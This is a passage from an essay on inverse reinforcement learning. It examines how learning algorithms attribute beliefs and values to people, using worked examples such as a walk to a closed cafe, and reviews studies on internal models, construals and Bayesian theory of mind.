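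Some newer algorithms have no transition model but still make an assumption about people's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who pay for serialized fiction one episode at a time. Whether readers pay depends on what they expect from the next episode. Nobody knows how to write down those expectations, so the algorithm learns from the episodes that actually followed. In effect, this assumes that readers' expectations are right on average. If readers keep paying because they expect a resolution but get another cliffhanger each time, the algorithm will infer that they like cliffhangers.

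Economists call this assumption rational expectations, meaning that people's subjective probabilities match the actual ones, and Rawat and Rust describe it as "a strong identifying assumption". The person and the robot in cooperative IRL also plan with the same model of the world, though only the person knows the reward they are working towards.

### Agreement with the learner, right or wrong

An algorithm that assumes rational expectations attributes to people beliefs that agree with its own transition model. Those beliefs are true only if the model is true, so the algorithm is not necessarily applying truth-maximizing charity, even though rational expectations means that people's beliefs match reality.

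The closed cafe shows the difference. Let p be the person's probability that a trip will end in a drink, as before, and let q be the learner's. To keep the algebra short, suppose the learner already knows that the trip itself is worth w = −1 and wants to find c, the value of the drink. It knows how often the person goes, so it chooses its estimate ĉ to satisfy qĉ + w = pc + w, which gives

ĉ = (p/q) × c

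This formula does not include the real chance of a drink, which is zero. The size of the error depends only on how much the two sets of beliefs differ.

| Case | Person's p | Learner's q | Inferred value of a drink (true value 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner right, person wrong | 0.9 | 0 | No value fits |
| Both wrong in the same way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Both wrong, learner less hopeful | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
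| Both wrong, learner more hopeful | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.67 |

The person and the learner can share a mistake, for example if both have read the same out-of-date opening hours for a cafe. The learner then gets the person's values exactly right but advises them to walk to a closed cafe. If the learner instead thinks the cafe opens on a random half of evenings, it will overestimate how much the person wants a drink and go to too much trouble to provide one. A learner that knows the cafe is closed does worst, because no value of c can explain trips that never lead to a drink, so it has to give up its correct belief about w.

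Herman and colleagues point to one way a learner's model can be wrong. Many algorithms estimate the transition probabilities from the demonstrations, but experts mostly visit the states they want to be in, so there is little data on the rest. Suppose local drivers avoid a bridge that ices over. The learner has no record of a car on the bridge, so it models the bridge as an ordinary road. Because it assumes the drivers share this model, it must infer that they dislike the bridge for some reason other than the ice.

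The shared-model assumption is much stricter than anything Davidson proposed. Davidson's interpreter can say that someone thinks the cafe is open when it is closed, and explain the mistake by the fact that they have not passed it since it closed. The algorithm requires the person to agree with the learner on every transition probability, which is level 5 on Thagard and Nisbett's scale, applied to beliefs about the effects of actions.

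The assumption is also not a form of knowledge-maximizing charity, even when the learner's model is accurate. Williamson's interpreter has to ask whether the person had any way of finding something out. A standard IRL algorithm credits a driver with knowing that a road reopened an hour ago, whether or not anyone announced it. It also credits people with the learner's false beliefs, which nobody could know. Russell's 1998 definition did include a record of what the agent saw and heard, which would help answer Williamson's question.

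### Where the assumption is reasonable

The taxi drivers are close to the best case. Ziebart and colleagues collected over 3,000 hours of driving from 25 of them across 12 weeks. People who drive around one city for a living probably know the roads at least as well as the learner does, and the roads seldom change. On trips that the algorithm had not seen, its best guess at the route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model in which drivers take the fastest roads. (The researchers discarded about 30% of the original trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, which may have removed some on which the driver was lost.)

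One use Ziebart and colleagues suggest is warning drivers about unexpected traffic on their route, which only makes sense if the learner has information the driver lacks. This is consistent with assuming a shared model as long as the learner infers the driver's preferences from ordinary trips and uses the traffic report only afterwards. If it added the traffic jam to its transition model and then learned from the trip that ran into it, it would infer that the driver likes being in traffic.

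Practice is the main reason to expect people to have accurate models. Ramachandran and Amir's example of a suitable expert is an agent that learned its policy by trial and error in the same environment. But trial and error corrects beliefs only about the actions someone tries. A driver who thinks the fast road is still closed never takes it, so never finds out that it has reopened. Experience therefore tends to correct mistakes that lead people to act but not mistakes that stop them from acting, which can't be distinguished from dislikes by observing behavior.

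The assumption also makes the problem much smaller. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns in an example with 10 states and 2 actions. Behaviour provides 10 independent choice probabilities, from which the learner has to infer 10 rewards (taking the reward for one action in each state as given, like the 0 for staying at home), a discount factor and 200 transition probabilities. Fixing the transition probabilities in advance removes 200 of the 211 unknowns. This is a strong practical argument, but it applies equally to any other fixed model of the person's beliefs, including a false one.

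Another argument for the shared-model assumption is that learners should not have too much freedom to call people mistaken. A learner that can attribute any false belief to people can explain away anything they do. If a patient refuses an operation, it can decide that the patient has misunderstood the risks and would really like to have it. Under the shared-model assumption, it has to treat the refusal as evidence of what the patient values. This protection for people's choices is worth having, but the learner can still misunderstand the reasons for them. If it thinks drivers avoid the icy bridge because they dislike the bridge, it will also steer them away in July, when the ice is gone.

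False beliefs do not matter if the aim is only to copy someone. Ziebart and colleagues assume that reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. A learner that encounters each feature as often as the person does will then do as well as the person, whatever the true weights are. A copy would set out for the closed cafe on 85% of evenings and never get a drink, just as the person does. False beliefs become a problem when someone uses the inferred rewards to help the person do better.

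### Can noise absorb the person's mistakes?

A defender of the assumption can say that nobody's beliefs match the learner's exactly and that the noise in the choice formula handles the difference, which is true for some errors. Suppose the cafe opens nine evenings in ten, and the learner is given this rate and w = −1. If the person's confidence that the cafe will be open is 0.8 on half the evenings and 1 on the others, they go on 84.1% of evenings, instead of the 84.6% they would with a steady and accurate 0.9, and the learner infers that a drink is worth 2.97 instead of 3. If their confidence is 0.8 every evening, the inferred value falls to 2.67, and more data will only narrow the learner's estimate around that value.

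The mistake about the closed cafe is larger, and it also biases the person's choice in the same direction every evening. Suppose a learner knows the cafe is closed and sees the person make the trip on 17 of 20 evenings. It compares two explanations, both with β = 1. In the first, the person dislikes the walk (w = −1) and goes out by mistake. In the second, the person likes the walk (w = 1.7). A single trip is about three times as likely under the second explanation, which a modest prior in favour of the first could outweigh. The whole record is about 2.7 million times as likely under the second.

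Even if the learner estimates the amount of noise, the true value of w still fits the record poorly. If the walk is a chore and leads to no drink, staying at home is the better option, and noise can raise the probability of going to one half at most. The record of 17 trips in 20 is over 200 times as likely for a person who goes 85% of the time as for one who goes half the time.

Steinhardt and Evans ran a simulation in which a random-noise model failed in a similar way. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that she cares about, and she puts it off until the last day. Their learner assumed that she was optimal apart from an unknown amount of random noise. An optimal person would do the task on the first day or not at all, so after six days of waiting the learner inferred with high confidence that Alice did not care about it. When she finished it on the last day, the estimate returned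 to roughly where it had started, because the learner now attributed all her behaviour to heavy noise. Alice procrastinates rather than holding a false belief, but in both cases the model treats a repeated deviation as random.

The early experiments could not have exposed this weakness. Ziebart and colleagues tested their 2010 method on a simulated helicopter and produced imperfect flights by adding random noise to the actions of an optimal controller. Ramachandran and Amir used two simulated experts, one whose training they had cut short and another that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The partly trained expert learned from the same transition probabilities that the learner used, and the other expert planned with them.

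The record of 17 trips to a closed cafe need not come from one person. Most people would learn after one or two trips, but Steinhardt and Evans expect much of the data for IRL to be short snapshots of many different people, because internet services already collect it. If 20 people each hear about the cafe and 17 of them make a single wasted trip, a learner that pools their choices has the same record to explain.

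### What a helper would do about the closed cafe

Now drop the simplification that the learner knows w, and give it the true model, in which the cafe is closed. The shared-model assumption sets p to 0, so the choice formula becomes

0.85 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0 × c + w))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w))

and therefore w = log(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.7. The true value is −1, so the learner has turned a chore into a pleasure. The value of the drink has dropped out of the formula, and whatever the learner thought about c beforehand it still thinks.

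These values predict the person's behaviour perfectly, so checking the predictions against the record will not reveal the mistake. Steinhardt and Evans warn more generally that a learner trained only to predict the actions in its data can easily reach wrong conclusions about values.

Suppose a household assistant uses the result to plan the person's evenings. It can suggest the walk or have a drink delivered to the person's home. As in the earlier example, it initially assigns equal probability to c being 3 or 0, so it expects a delivered drink to be worth 1.5. The walk scores 1.7, so the assistant recommends it. In fact, the drink would have been worth 3, and the walk leaves the person worse off by 1.

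The simplest way to help would be to tell the person that the cafe has closed. They would then go on 27% of evenings instead of 85%, and the average loss from wasted walks would fall from 0.85 to 0.27 an evening. But the assistant assumes that people already share its model of the world, so it has no reason to tell them this or anything else about how the world works.

### How common the assumption still is

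Ramachandran and Amir ended their 2007 paper by asking how robust their results would be if "the transition function of the actor and the learner differed". Nine years later, Herman and colleagues knew of no study of how well IRL copes with a wrong transition model, though later theorems measure how much it worsens the results. The transition functions might differ because the actor and the learner have different bodies, so that the same action really has different effects, or because they have different beliefs about the same world.

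Recent overviews of learning from demonstrations address the first reading. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, discusses robots whose motors differ from human muscles in friction or in the force they can apply, so that no action open to the robot has the same effect as the person's. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, warns that an expert's best policy may not be best for a robot with different dynamics, shape or capabilities. In both cases the difficulty is what the robot can do, and it can arise even when all the expert's beliefs are correct. Rawat and Rust's August 2026 survey does treat beliefs as something to infer alongside preferences, and presents rational expectations as one way to make the problem solvable. The shared model still looks like the default for learning from actions, though these few works cannot show what share of the field relies on that assumption.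 The question of belief also arises, in another form, in methods that learn from people's comparisons.

Some recent research depends more heavily than the early papers did on the assumption that the person shares the learner's model of the world. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses which of several environments, each with different dynamics, the expert should demonstrate a task in. Earlier work had shown that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can identify the expert's reward function. This inference depends on the expert adjusting fully to each change in dynamics. A person new to an environment is unlikely to have done so, and the learner would then mistake habits from the old environment for preferences.

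## The view that the person acts well on a mistaken model of how the world works

A learner can give up the shared-model assumption and still assume that people choose sensibly. It looks for an internal model, possibly a mistaken one, under which the person's recorded actions would have been close to optimal. Such a learner can explain a walk to a closed cafe by a false belief that the cafe is open, which the standard algorithms cannot do. But it must infer both the belief p and what the person wants from the same actions, so it needs extra information. The earliest methods of this kind got that information by observing subjects on tasks where the researchers already knew what the subjects wanted.

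### Monkeys steering a cursor

Golub, Chase and Yu (2013), in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, inferred what a monkey expected its own commands to do. The monkey moved a computer cursor through a brain-machine interface, a device that turns recorded brain activity into movement. Because the researchers knew the goal of the task, they could infer the monkey's beliefs about the interface from its commands. The internal model they inferred differed from the real interface and explained the commands significantly better than the real interface did.

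A fuller study of two rhesus monkeys followed from Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*. Their interface moved the cursor according to a simple rule:

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ + b

Here xₜ is the cursor's position and velocity, uₜ is the activity of tens of neurons, and the experimenters chose A, B and b. The monkey's internal model has the same form but its own values of A, B and b. Visual feedback took 100 milliseconds to affect one monkey's commands and 133 milliseconds to affect the other's, so each monkey had to predict the cursor's current position. The method assumes that the monkey makes this prediction with its internal model and then aims straight at the target. The method then picks the internal model's parameter values that best fit this assumption.

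The monkeys hit nearly every target, but the cursor sometimes took a roundabout path. On trials not used for fitting, the mismatch between the internal model and the real interface explained about 65% of the error in the cursor's direction (70% for one monkey and 59% for the other). Under the inferred model, the same brain activity pointed at the target throughout, and Golub and colleagues write that the behaviour then looks "remarkably rational". Without that model, an observer might have attributed the detours to noise or boredom.

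This result depended on the neural recordings. Internal models that the researchers fitted to the cursor's movements alone left errors at least as large as the cursor's own. An IRL learner usually has only the equivalent of the cursor's movements.

### Separate parameters for rewards, beliefs and facts

Herman and colleagues' method, simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics, has separate parameters for the reward function, the agent's believed dynamics and the real dynamics. It adjusts all three step by step to make the whole record as probable as possible. The agent's actions are the only evidence it has about both the agent's beliefs and the agent's rewards.

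The experiments avoided this difficulty by setting the agent's beliefs equal to reality, as *Where Do You Think You're Going?* later pointed out. The simulated agent crossed a landscape taken from satellite images, where a step went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest. Because the learner assumed the agent knew these odds, it could treat a detour around the forest as evidence that the forest was hard to cross, even where no demonstration had entered it. It learned the dynamics more accurately than methods that used only the observed moves, especially when there were few demonstrations.

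This is agreement-maximizing charity in the opposite direction, because the learner revises its own model until it agrees with the person. It can correct the mistake about the icy bridge, because the learner can infer that the bridge is slippery when local drivers avoid it. It works badly when the person is wrong. A learner told that someone liked the drink and disliked the walk, but given no record of how their trips ended, would infer from 17 trips in 20 that the cafe was probably open. Herman and colleagues left the difference between the expert's beliefs and the real dynamics for later work.

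### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

Reddy, Dragan and Levine took up that difference two years later in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. Their method first learns a person's internal model from tasks whose rewards the researchers know. It then holds that model fixed and uses it to infer what the person wants on new tasks.

The method ties beliefs to actions through a pair of equations called the soft Bellman equation. With M for the internal model, they are

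Q(s, a) = Σ M(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

The first equation is the earlier formula for Q, with the person's internal model in place of the real one and a reward that can also depend on the state reached. The second defines V as a smoothed version of the value of the best action. For example, if two actions are worth 1.7 and 0, V is about 1.87. The choice formula then turns Q into a probability for each action.

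The algorithm keeps a separate estimate of Q for each training task, because the rewards differ, but a single M for all of them. It looks for the estimates of Q that make the recorded actions most probable, under the constraint that each Q must follow from M and the known rewards. Without the constraint, any Q that fitted the actions would do, and the fit would reveal nothing about beliefs. In practice Reddy and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty, so that the algorithm minimizes

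−Σ log P(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ (Q(s, a) − the value that M and R imply)²

where ρ sets how heavily violations count. When there are too many states to check, the algorithm checks a random sample of them and assumes that M predicts a single next state for each action.

The method could in principle run without known rewards, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the correct internal model too hard to learn. Even known rewards are not enough if there is only one training task. Suppose the task is to reach a target, and a user presses the left button. This press, like any other, is consistent with a user who believed that it led straight to the target. With many targets in different places, the same M has to account for the user pressing left for some targets and not others, and "left moves me left" becomes the simplest belief that fits.

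Reddy and colleagues also tried a prior that keeps the internal model near the real one. It assumes that a user who takes action a means to take some action a*, and expects the result that a* would really have:

M(s′ | s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a*) f(a* | s, a)

The sum runs over all available actions a*, and the algorithm learns f, the probability that a user who takes action a intends a*. Under this prior, users can be wrong about which button has which effect, but not about which effects are available.

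### Scrambled buttons and a lunar lander

The simulated tests used a grid of 49 squares, any of which could be the target. Each simulated user had a scrambled idea of what the four movement buttons did, but pressed them almost optimally given that idea. The algorithm recovered the users' beliefs more accurately with more training tasks. The prior helped in some cases when the scrambling was the same everywhere on the grid, but had mixed effects when the scrambling varied from place to place.

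Reddy and colleagues compared ways of learning rewards from these confused users. They scored each method by how much true reward a policy would collect if it were optimized for the inferred rewards. Standard IRL, which assumed that the users knew what the buttons did, learned the wrong rewards. The same IRL algorithm learned accurate rewards when it was given the internal model learned from the training tasks. A version of Herman and colleagues' method that inferred rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method. A peer reviewer of *Where Do You Think You're Going?* had asked for such a comparison because comparing the method with standard IRL looked unfair. The simulated users behaved just as the two-stage method assumes people do, so the comparison shows only how much the method helps when its assumption is correct.

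The study with people used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twelve people played 45 rounds without help and 45 with help, in varying order. Given the aim of the game, the algorithm searched 100 random settings of its physics for the one under which the players' unassisted moves made the most sense. Game speed mattered far more than the other physical parameters. The players acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did, which amounts to underestimating gravity, and they often crashed.

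The assistance used the inferred model to carry out what a player seemed to intend. For each button press, the system worked out where the craft would have gone under the inferred physics, then chose the action that came closest to sending it there under the real physics. Players landed successfully far more often with this help (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed far less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). The craft moved 30% more slowly on average, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. They also rated a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

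| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |

Nearly all the players understood the task, which supports treating the reward as known. It is less clear that they had false beliefs about the physics. A reviewer of *Where Do You Think You're Going?* wondered whether the grid-world users knew how the controls worked but couldn't pick the right action in time. This doubt is stronger for Lunar Lander, which is fast. Someone who understands gravity but reacts late will play like someone who thinks the game is slow. The model that Reddy and colleagues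 fitted to each participant matched the one fitted to the earlier participants, so the players seem to have shared an error. That error could be a misjudgement of gravity or a limit on how fast people decide.

The assistance helps in either case, so its success does not settle the question. The evidence that the inferred model leads to better estimates of what people want comes from the simulated users. The Lunar Lander study did not test this.

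### Coherence without correspondence

These methods keep Davidson's assumption that the person being interpreted is coherent and drop his other assumption, correspondence. The person's actions must make sense given their expectations, but those expectations can be as wrong as the evidence requires. Davidson's interpreter needed correspondence to get started, because without it she could not separate belief from meaning. Reddy and colleagues start from desires instead. Standard IRL fixes the person's beliefs and solves for the rewards, while their method fixes the rewards on the training tasks, solves for the beliefs, and only then solves for unknown rewards.

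The method can therefore infer people's beliefs only if researchers first specify what those people want. This is easy in a video game, but in everyday life researchers would have to get people to pursue a stated goal, and a reviewer of *Where Do You Think You're Going?* asked how anyone would do this in a real application. Any error in the stated goal becomes an error in the inferred beliefs, which the learner carries over to the new tasks.

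*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) relies on known rewards even more. It trains a model on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, so that the model learns to predict rewards from behaviour without modelling how people plan or what they believe. The model inferred rewards from suboptimal robot demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. Instead of coherence, the method requires that new people go wrong in the same ways as the people in the training data.

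Reddy and colleagues' prior on the internal model restores part of correspondence by limiting which errors the learner can attribute to the person, but the limit is stricter than it looks. Suppose the cafe is closed and nothing the person can do from home will produce a drink. No intended action could then lead to one, so the prior gives the belief "going will get me a drink" a probability of zero. The learner has to conclude that the person enjoys the walk, just as it would under the shared-model assumption.

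Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a prior whose strength the programmer can adjust. They infer rewards and beliefs together, without training tasks, and favour internal models that would have predicted what really happened:

P(M) ∝ exp(λ Σ log M(s′ | s, a))

The sum runs over every recorded step. The number λ represents how accurate the programmer assumes the person's model to be. When λ = 0, only coherence is left.

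A version of the cafe example shows the effect of λ. The learner is given the true values w = −1 and c = 3, and it observes the person make 17 trips in 20 evenings without ever getting a drink. When λ is 0.001, the most probable value of p is 0.90, which is almost exactly right. It falls to 0.71 when λ is 0.1 and to 0.28 when λ is 1. When λ is 10 it is 0, so the learner treats most of the trips as noise and infers that the person knows the cafe is closed.

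If the learner must also infer w and c, and treats all their values as equally likely beforehand, the strength of the prior on beliefs no longer affects its conclusion. Many combinations of p, c and w explain the trips equally well, and among these the one with p = 0 has the highest prior probability for any λ above zero. The learner therefore infers that the person knows the cafe is closed and likes the walk. Even with a tolerant prior on beliefs, the learner will not recognize a walker's mistake unless it also has some reason to doubt that people enjoy the walk.

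At λ = 0, the method has no basis for choosing between these combinations. Wei and colleagues observe that without some such restriction, a truly high reward cannot be distinguished from falsely optimistic beliefs, and more general results on what can be inferred from behaviour support this. Wei and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 5 grid where an expert walks from one corner to the opposite one and cannot move diagonally. With λ at 0.001, which they regard as roughly Herman and colleagues' method, the learner inferred an internal model that included diagonal moves, most of them towards the goal, and so explained the expert's behaviour partly by falsely optimistic beliefs. It also spread the inferred reward widely, giving the goal corner a share of 0.21 when the true share was 1. With λ at 0.5, the goal's share rose to 0.43 and the learner inferred fewer impossible moves.

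The expert in that test had no false beliefs, so the test favoured a strong prior. Wei and colleagues leave open which priors would suit people who are biased or mistaken.

### A contented walker mistaken for a thirsty one

A learner that can attribute false beliefs can attribute them to people who have none. For example, a person might know that the cafe is closed, have no interest in what it sells, and enjoy the walk. Then p = 0, c = 0 and w = 1.7, so the value of going is 1.7 and they set out on 85% of evenings, exactly as often as the person who dislikes the walk and expects a drink.

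Suppose the learner presumes that walks are a chore, with w = −1, and that a drink is worth 3. If ŵ and ĉ are the values it presumes, it infers the belief

p̂ = (pc + w − ŵ) / ĉ = (0 + 1.7 + 1) / 3 = 0.9

The learner concludes that someone who knows the cafe is closed is 90% sure that it is open. This error about the belief comes entirely from the learner's mistake about the walk. A learner that assumes w = −1 but must infer c does no better. Under that assumption pc must be 2.7, and since p cannot exceed 1, the learner infers that a drink is worth at least 2.7 to a person who does not care for one.

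Under the shared-model assumption, the learner mistook the walker's false belief for a liking for walks. Here it can make the opposite mistake, attributing a false belief to someone who likes walks. Both accounts predict the walker's record perfectly.

An assistant that worked like the one in Lunar Lander would look for the action that best delivers what the walker seems to expect, so it would have a drink sent to the house in place of the walk. This would help a great deal if the walker really was mistaken, because they would get a drink worth 3 instead of a wasted trip worth −1. But the contented walker would lose an outing worth 1.7 and get a drink they did not want.

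This learner would learn nothing from how the walker responds to being told that the cafe has closed. Reddy and colleagues treat the internal model as fixed, which they consider reasonable for people who have practised with a system and still find it unintuitive. A learner with a fixed p̂ of 0.9 predicts trips on 85% of evenings both before and after the news. The contented walker already knew about the closure and keeps going at the same rate, so the response gives the learner no evidence against its model. The assumption of a fixed model is doubtful for other people too. *Simplified internal models in human control of complex objects* describes experiments in which people reached for targets while a machine pushed their arms off course, and learned to cancel out the push within a single session.

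### Planning with a simple model while knowing better

People can also act on a mistaken model without believing it. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that users might know the real dynamics perfectly but plan with a simpler version because the full one takes too much computation.

Suppose the cafe closes one evening in ten, on dates the person knows, and a wasted trip lowers their reward by 1. Setting out every evening without thinking about the dates lowers it by 0.1 an evening on average. If the effort of keeping track of the dates would lower it by more than that, it makes sense to plan as though the cafe never closed. A learner that sees the person arrive at a locked door will infer a false belief, even though the person could have told the learner the closing dates.

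Cognitive scientists call a simplified model of this kind a *construal*. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) scores each construal by its usefulness minus the number of objects the person has to keep in mind. People are more likely to choose a construal with a higher score, but they don't always choose the best one.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) built construals into IRL by having the learner infer the reward function and the construal together. In one example, a person stands in a bike lane. A learner that assumes the person has the bike lane in mind might infer that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle. In the paper's experiment, simulated walkers crossed three mazes to reach a pink goal or a yellow one. Large blocks stood in the way, some with notches that a walker could pass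 through. A walker who preferred pink but overlooked the notches could reach it in only one maze, and went to yellow in the other two.

A learner that assumed everyone used the notches inferred with confidence that this walker preferred yellow. The learner that also considered a construal without notches inferred correctly that the walker preferred pink. It could do this without any task on which the rewards were known because it had only two construals to choose between and saw the same preferences at work in several mazes, including one where the notches made no difference to which goals the walker could reach. This is level 3 charity in Thagard and Nisbett's sense, because the learner may attribute an error only if it already has an account of that error. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a short list of errors written in advance would not be enough in real settings, where someone might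 overlook any of countless features.

They also asked 100 people to judge the walkers' preferences. In the difficult case 70% answered correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Across the four cases, people's judgements correlated at 0.970 with those of the learner that considered construals and at 0.757 with those of the learner that did not, though four cases are very few for a correlation. The instructions told participants that some walkers might not notice the notches and that walkers always choose their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. People reasoned well from these assumptions, but the study does not show that they would have made them without being told.

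The same internal model explains the route of a walker who has never heard of notches and of one who knows about them but leaves them out of the plan, so the difference doesn't matter for inferring rewards. It does matter when the stakes rise. If the penalty for a wasted trip to the cafe were 20 instead of 1, a walker who ignored the closing dates would lose 2 an evening. Someone who knew the dates would probably start to check them, while someone who believed that the cafe never closed would carry on as before.

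In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) try to infer what people tend to ignore. They suggest that someone who learned to drive in North Dakota will watch for ice by habit, while someone from southern California may not. Their simulated drivers cross a small grid where the penalty is 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, and ice makes the car slip sideways with probability 0.4. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses one patch but avoids another near parked cars, while a driver with a strong tendency crosses both.

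As in Reddy and colleagues' work, the learner knows the rewards and infers only the bias. With 1,000 simulated drivers, it estimated a tendency to ignore cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Parked cars matter so much to a plan that drivers usually attend to them whatever their bias, so the bias seldom shows in their driving. Banerjee and colleagues also applied the method to traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, again with simulated drivers.

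If inattention is the problem, the learner can try to remove it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot collects some demonstrations, directs the person's attention to features that those demonstrations left unclear, and then collects more. The method assumes that the same reward function explains both sets, but that people's choices follow some features less closely in the first. It treats inattention as extra noise rather than a mistaken model, so it suits people who know how the world works but have overlooked part of it. Pointing out the ice will help a distracted driver from North Dakota, but a driver who has never encountered ice also needs to be told what it does.

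## The view that the person believes what their evidence supports

Some methods infer what a person believes from what they have seen, whereas others infer an internal model from actions alone. For example, someone who has always lived in southern California has probably never driven on ice, and the first kind of method would use that fact to infer what they believe about icy roads. The belief can still be false if the person's evidence was misleading or out of date.

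### Decisions by someone who cannot see everything

These methods extend the Markov decision process, in which the person always knows the current state, to the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). In a POMDP, the person receives only an *observation* o, such as a lit window or a neighbour's remark, which has probability O(o | s) when the true state is s. The person therefore acts on a *belief* b, which gives a probability to each possible state.

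After each action and observation the person updates this belief in two steps. They work out where the action has probably taken them, and then give more weight to the states that make the observation likely:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum runs over all the states the person might have been in. When the neighbour mentioned the cafe's dark windows, the person had done nothing that affected the cafe, so only the second step changed their belief that it was open, which fell from 0.9 to 0.53.

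The choice formula stays the same, except that the expected value Q depends on the belief instead of the state. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) explains that a POMDP is equivalent to an ordinary decision process whose states are beliefs, so standard planning algorithms can solve it once they divide the range of beliefs into steps.

Someone who plans over beliefs can also work out how much information is worth to them. A person who is 90% sure that the cafe is open expects to gain 1.7 by setting out. If they phone first and go only when it is open, they expect 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 1.8, so the call is worth making only if the bother of it lowers their reward by less than 0.1. Someone who finds phone calls tiresome may sensibly skip it, and a learner that saw this should not conclude that they were indifferent to the drink. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed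 Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) builds an inference method on this idea. Its agent chooses how accurately to observe the state, and greater accuracy carries a higher information cost. An analyst who sees the agent's choices can derive a range of possible values for both its rewards and its information cost.

### The student and the food trucks

Harold walks to the campus library one Sunday and finds it locked. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, suggest that he probably wants a book and wrongly believes the library opens on Sundays. If he turned up at midnight on a Saturday, he more plausibly expected it to be closed and needed the book badly enough to try anyway. If he arrived after hours carrying a book due the next day, he might know the library was closed and be looking for the night drop box. Harold walks to the library in all three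 cases, but the explanation changes with what he is likely to know.

Psychologists call the ability to explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires *theory of mind*. The 2011 paper's model, also called Bayesian theory of mind, treats an observer as inverting a POMDP. The observer starts with a prior over the person's desires and initial beliefs, works out what the person could see at each step, updates the person's beliefs by Bayes' rule, and calculates how probable each action was. The updating step is the paper's "principle of rational belief", and its principle of rational action is noisily optimal choice, as in most IRL.

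The later paper *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) compares the model with human judgements. In one scenario, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit a campus that has only two parking spots for them. A hungry student leaves an office and can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and turns back to eat Korean food. People who watched this judged that the student liked Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was probably behind the building, although it never appeared.

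The model reaches the same conclusion because it assumes the student slightly prefers to walk less. The student must have had a reason to walk past the Korean truck, and it cannot have been the Lebanese truck, because the student rejected it. A learner that assumed the student knew where every truck was could not explain the detour.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of this kind and rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had expected to find in the hidden spot. In the second, 176 people saw only a walker's path. They knew which food the walker preferred and had to use the path to work out where three food carts stood. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements.

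| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Where the carts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from the walker's movement, with no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second row shows the shared-model assumption, which does moderately well on desires, because people usually walk towards what they want, but fails completely on beliefs. The 2011 paper also tested a version in which the student starts with a belief and never revises it, somewhat like the fixed internal models of Reddy and colleagues. Its correlations were 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs, compared with 0.90 and 0.76 for the paper's full model.

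These figures measure agreement with human interpreters. The student was an animation with no beliefs, so the experiments show that people apply this kind of charity to one another, but not how often it makes them right. The evidence is also weaker for beliefs than for desires, since simple movement cues predicted the belief ratings almost as well as the full model did. The 2017 analysis excludes five animations in which the student took a longer route than any belief or desire could justify. Such cases accounted for most of the largest errors in the 2011 analysis, which included them. Baker and colleagues add that people may plan well when walking to food but much less well in other situations, and that observers might still expect good planning where there is none.

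In the second experiment, as in Herman and colleagues' method, the observer learns about the world by assuming that the person is right about it. But the observer trusts the walker only about carts that the walker could see, which is a sensible limit. A learner with that limit could still infer from local drivers that a bridge is icy, but would not infer this from a visitor who had never been near the bridge.

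### False beliefs alongside temptation

A person who ends up somewhere surprising may have been misinformed, or may have given in to temptation. Evans and colleagues built a model that can attribute either. It describes each possible person by five components:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

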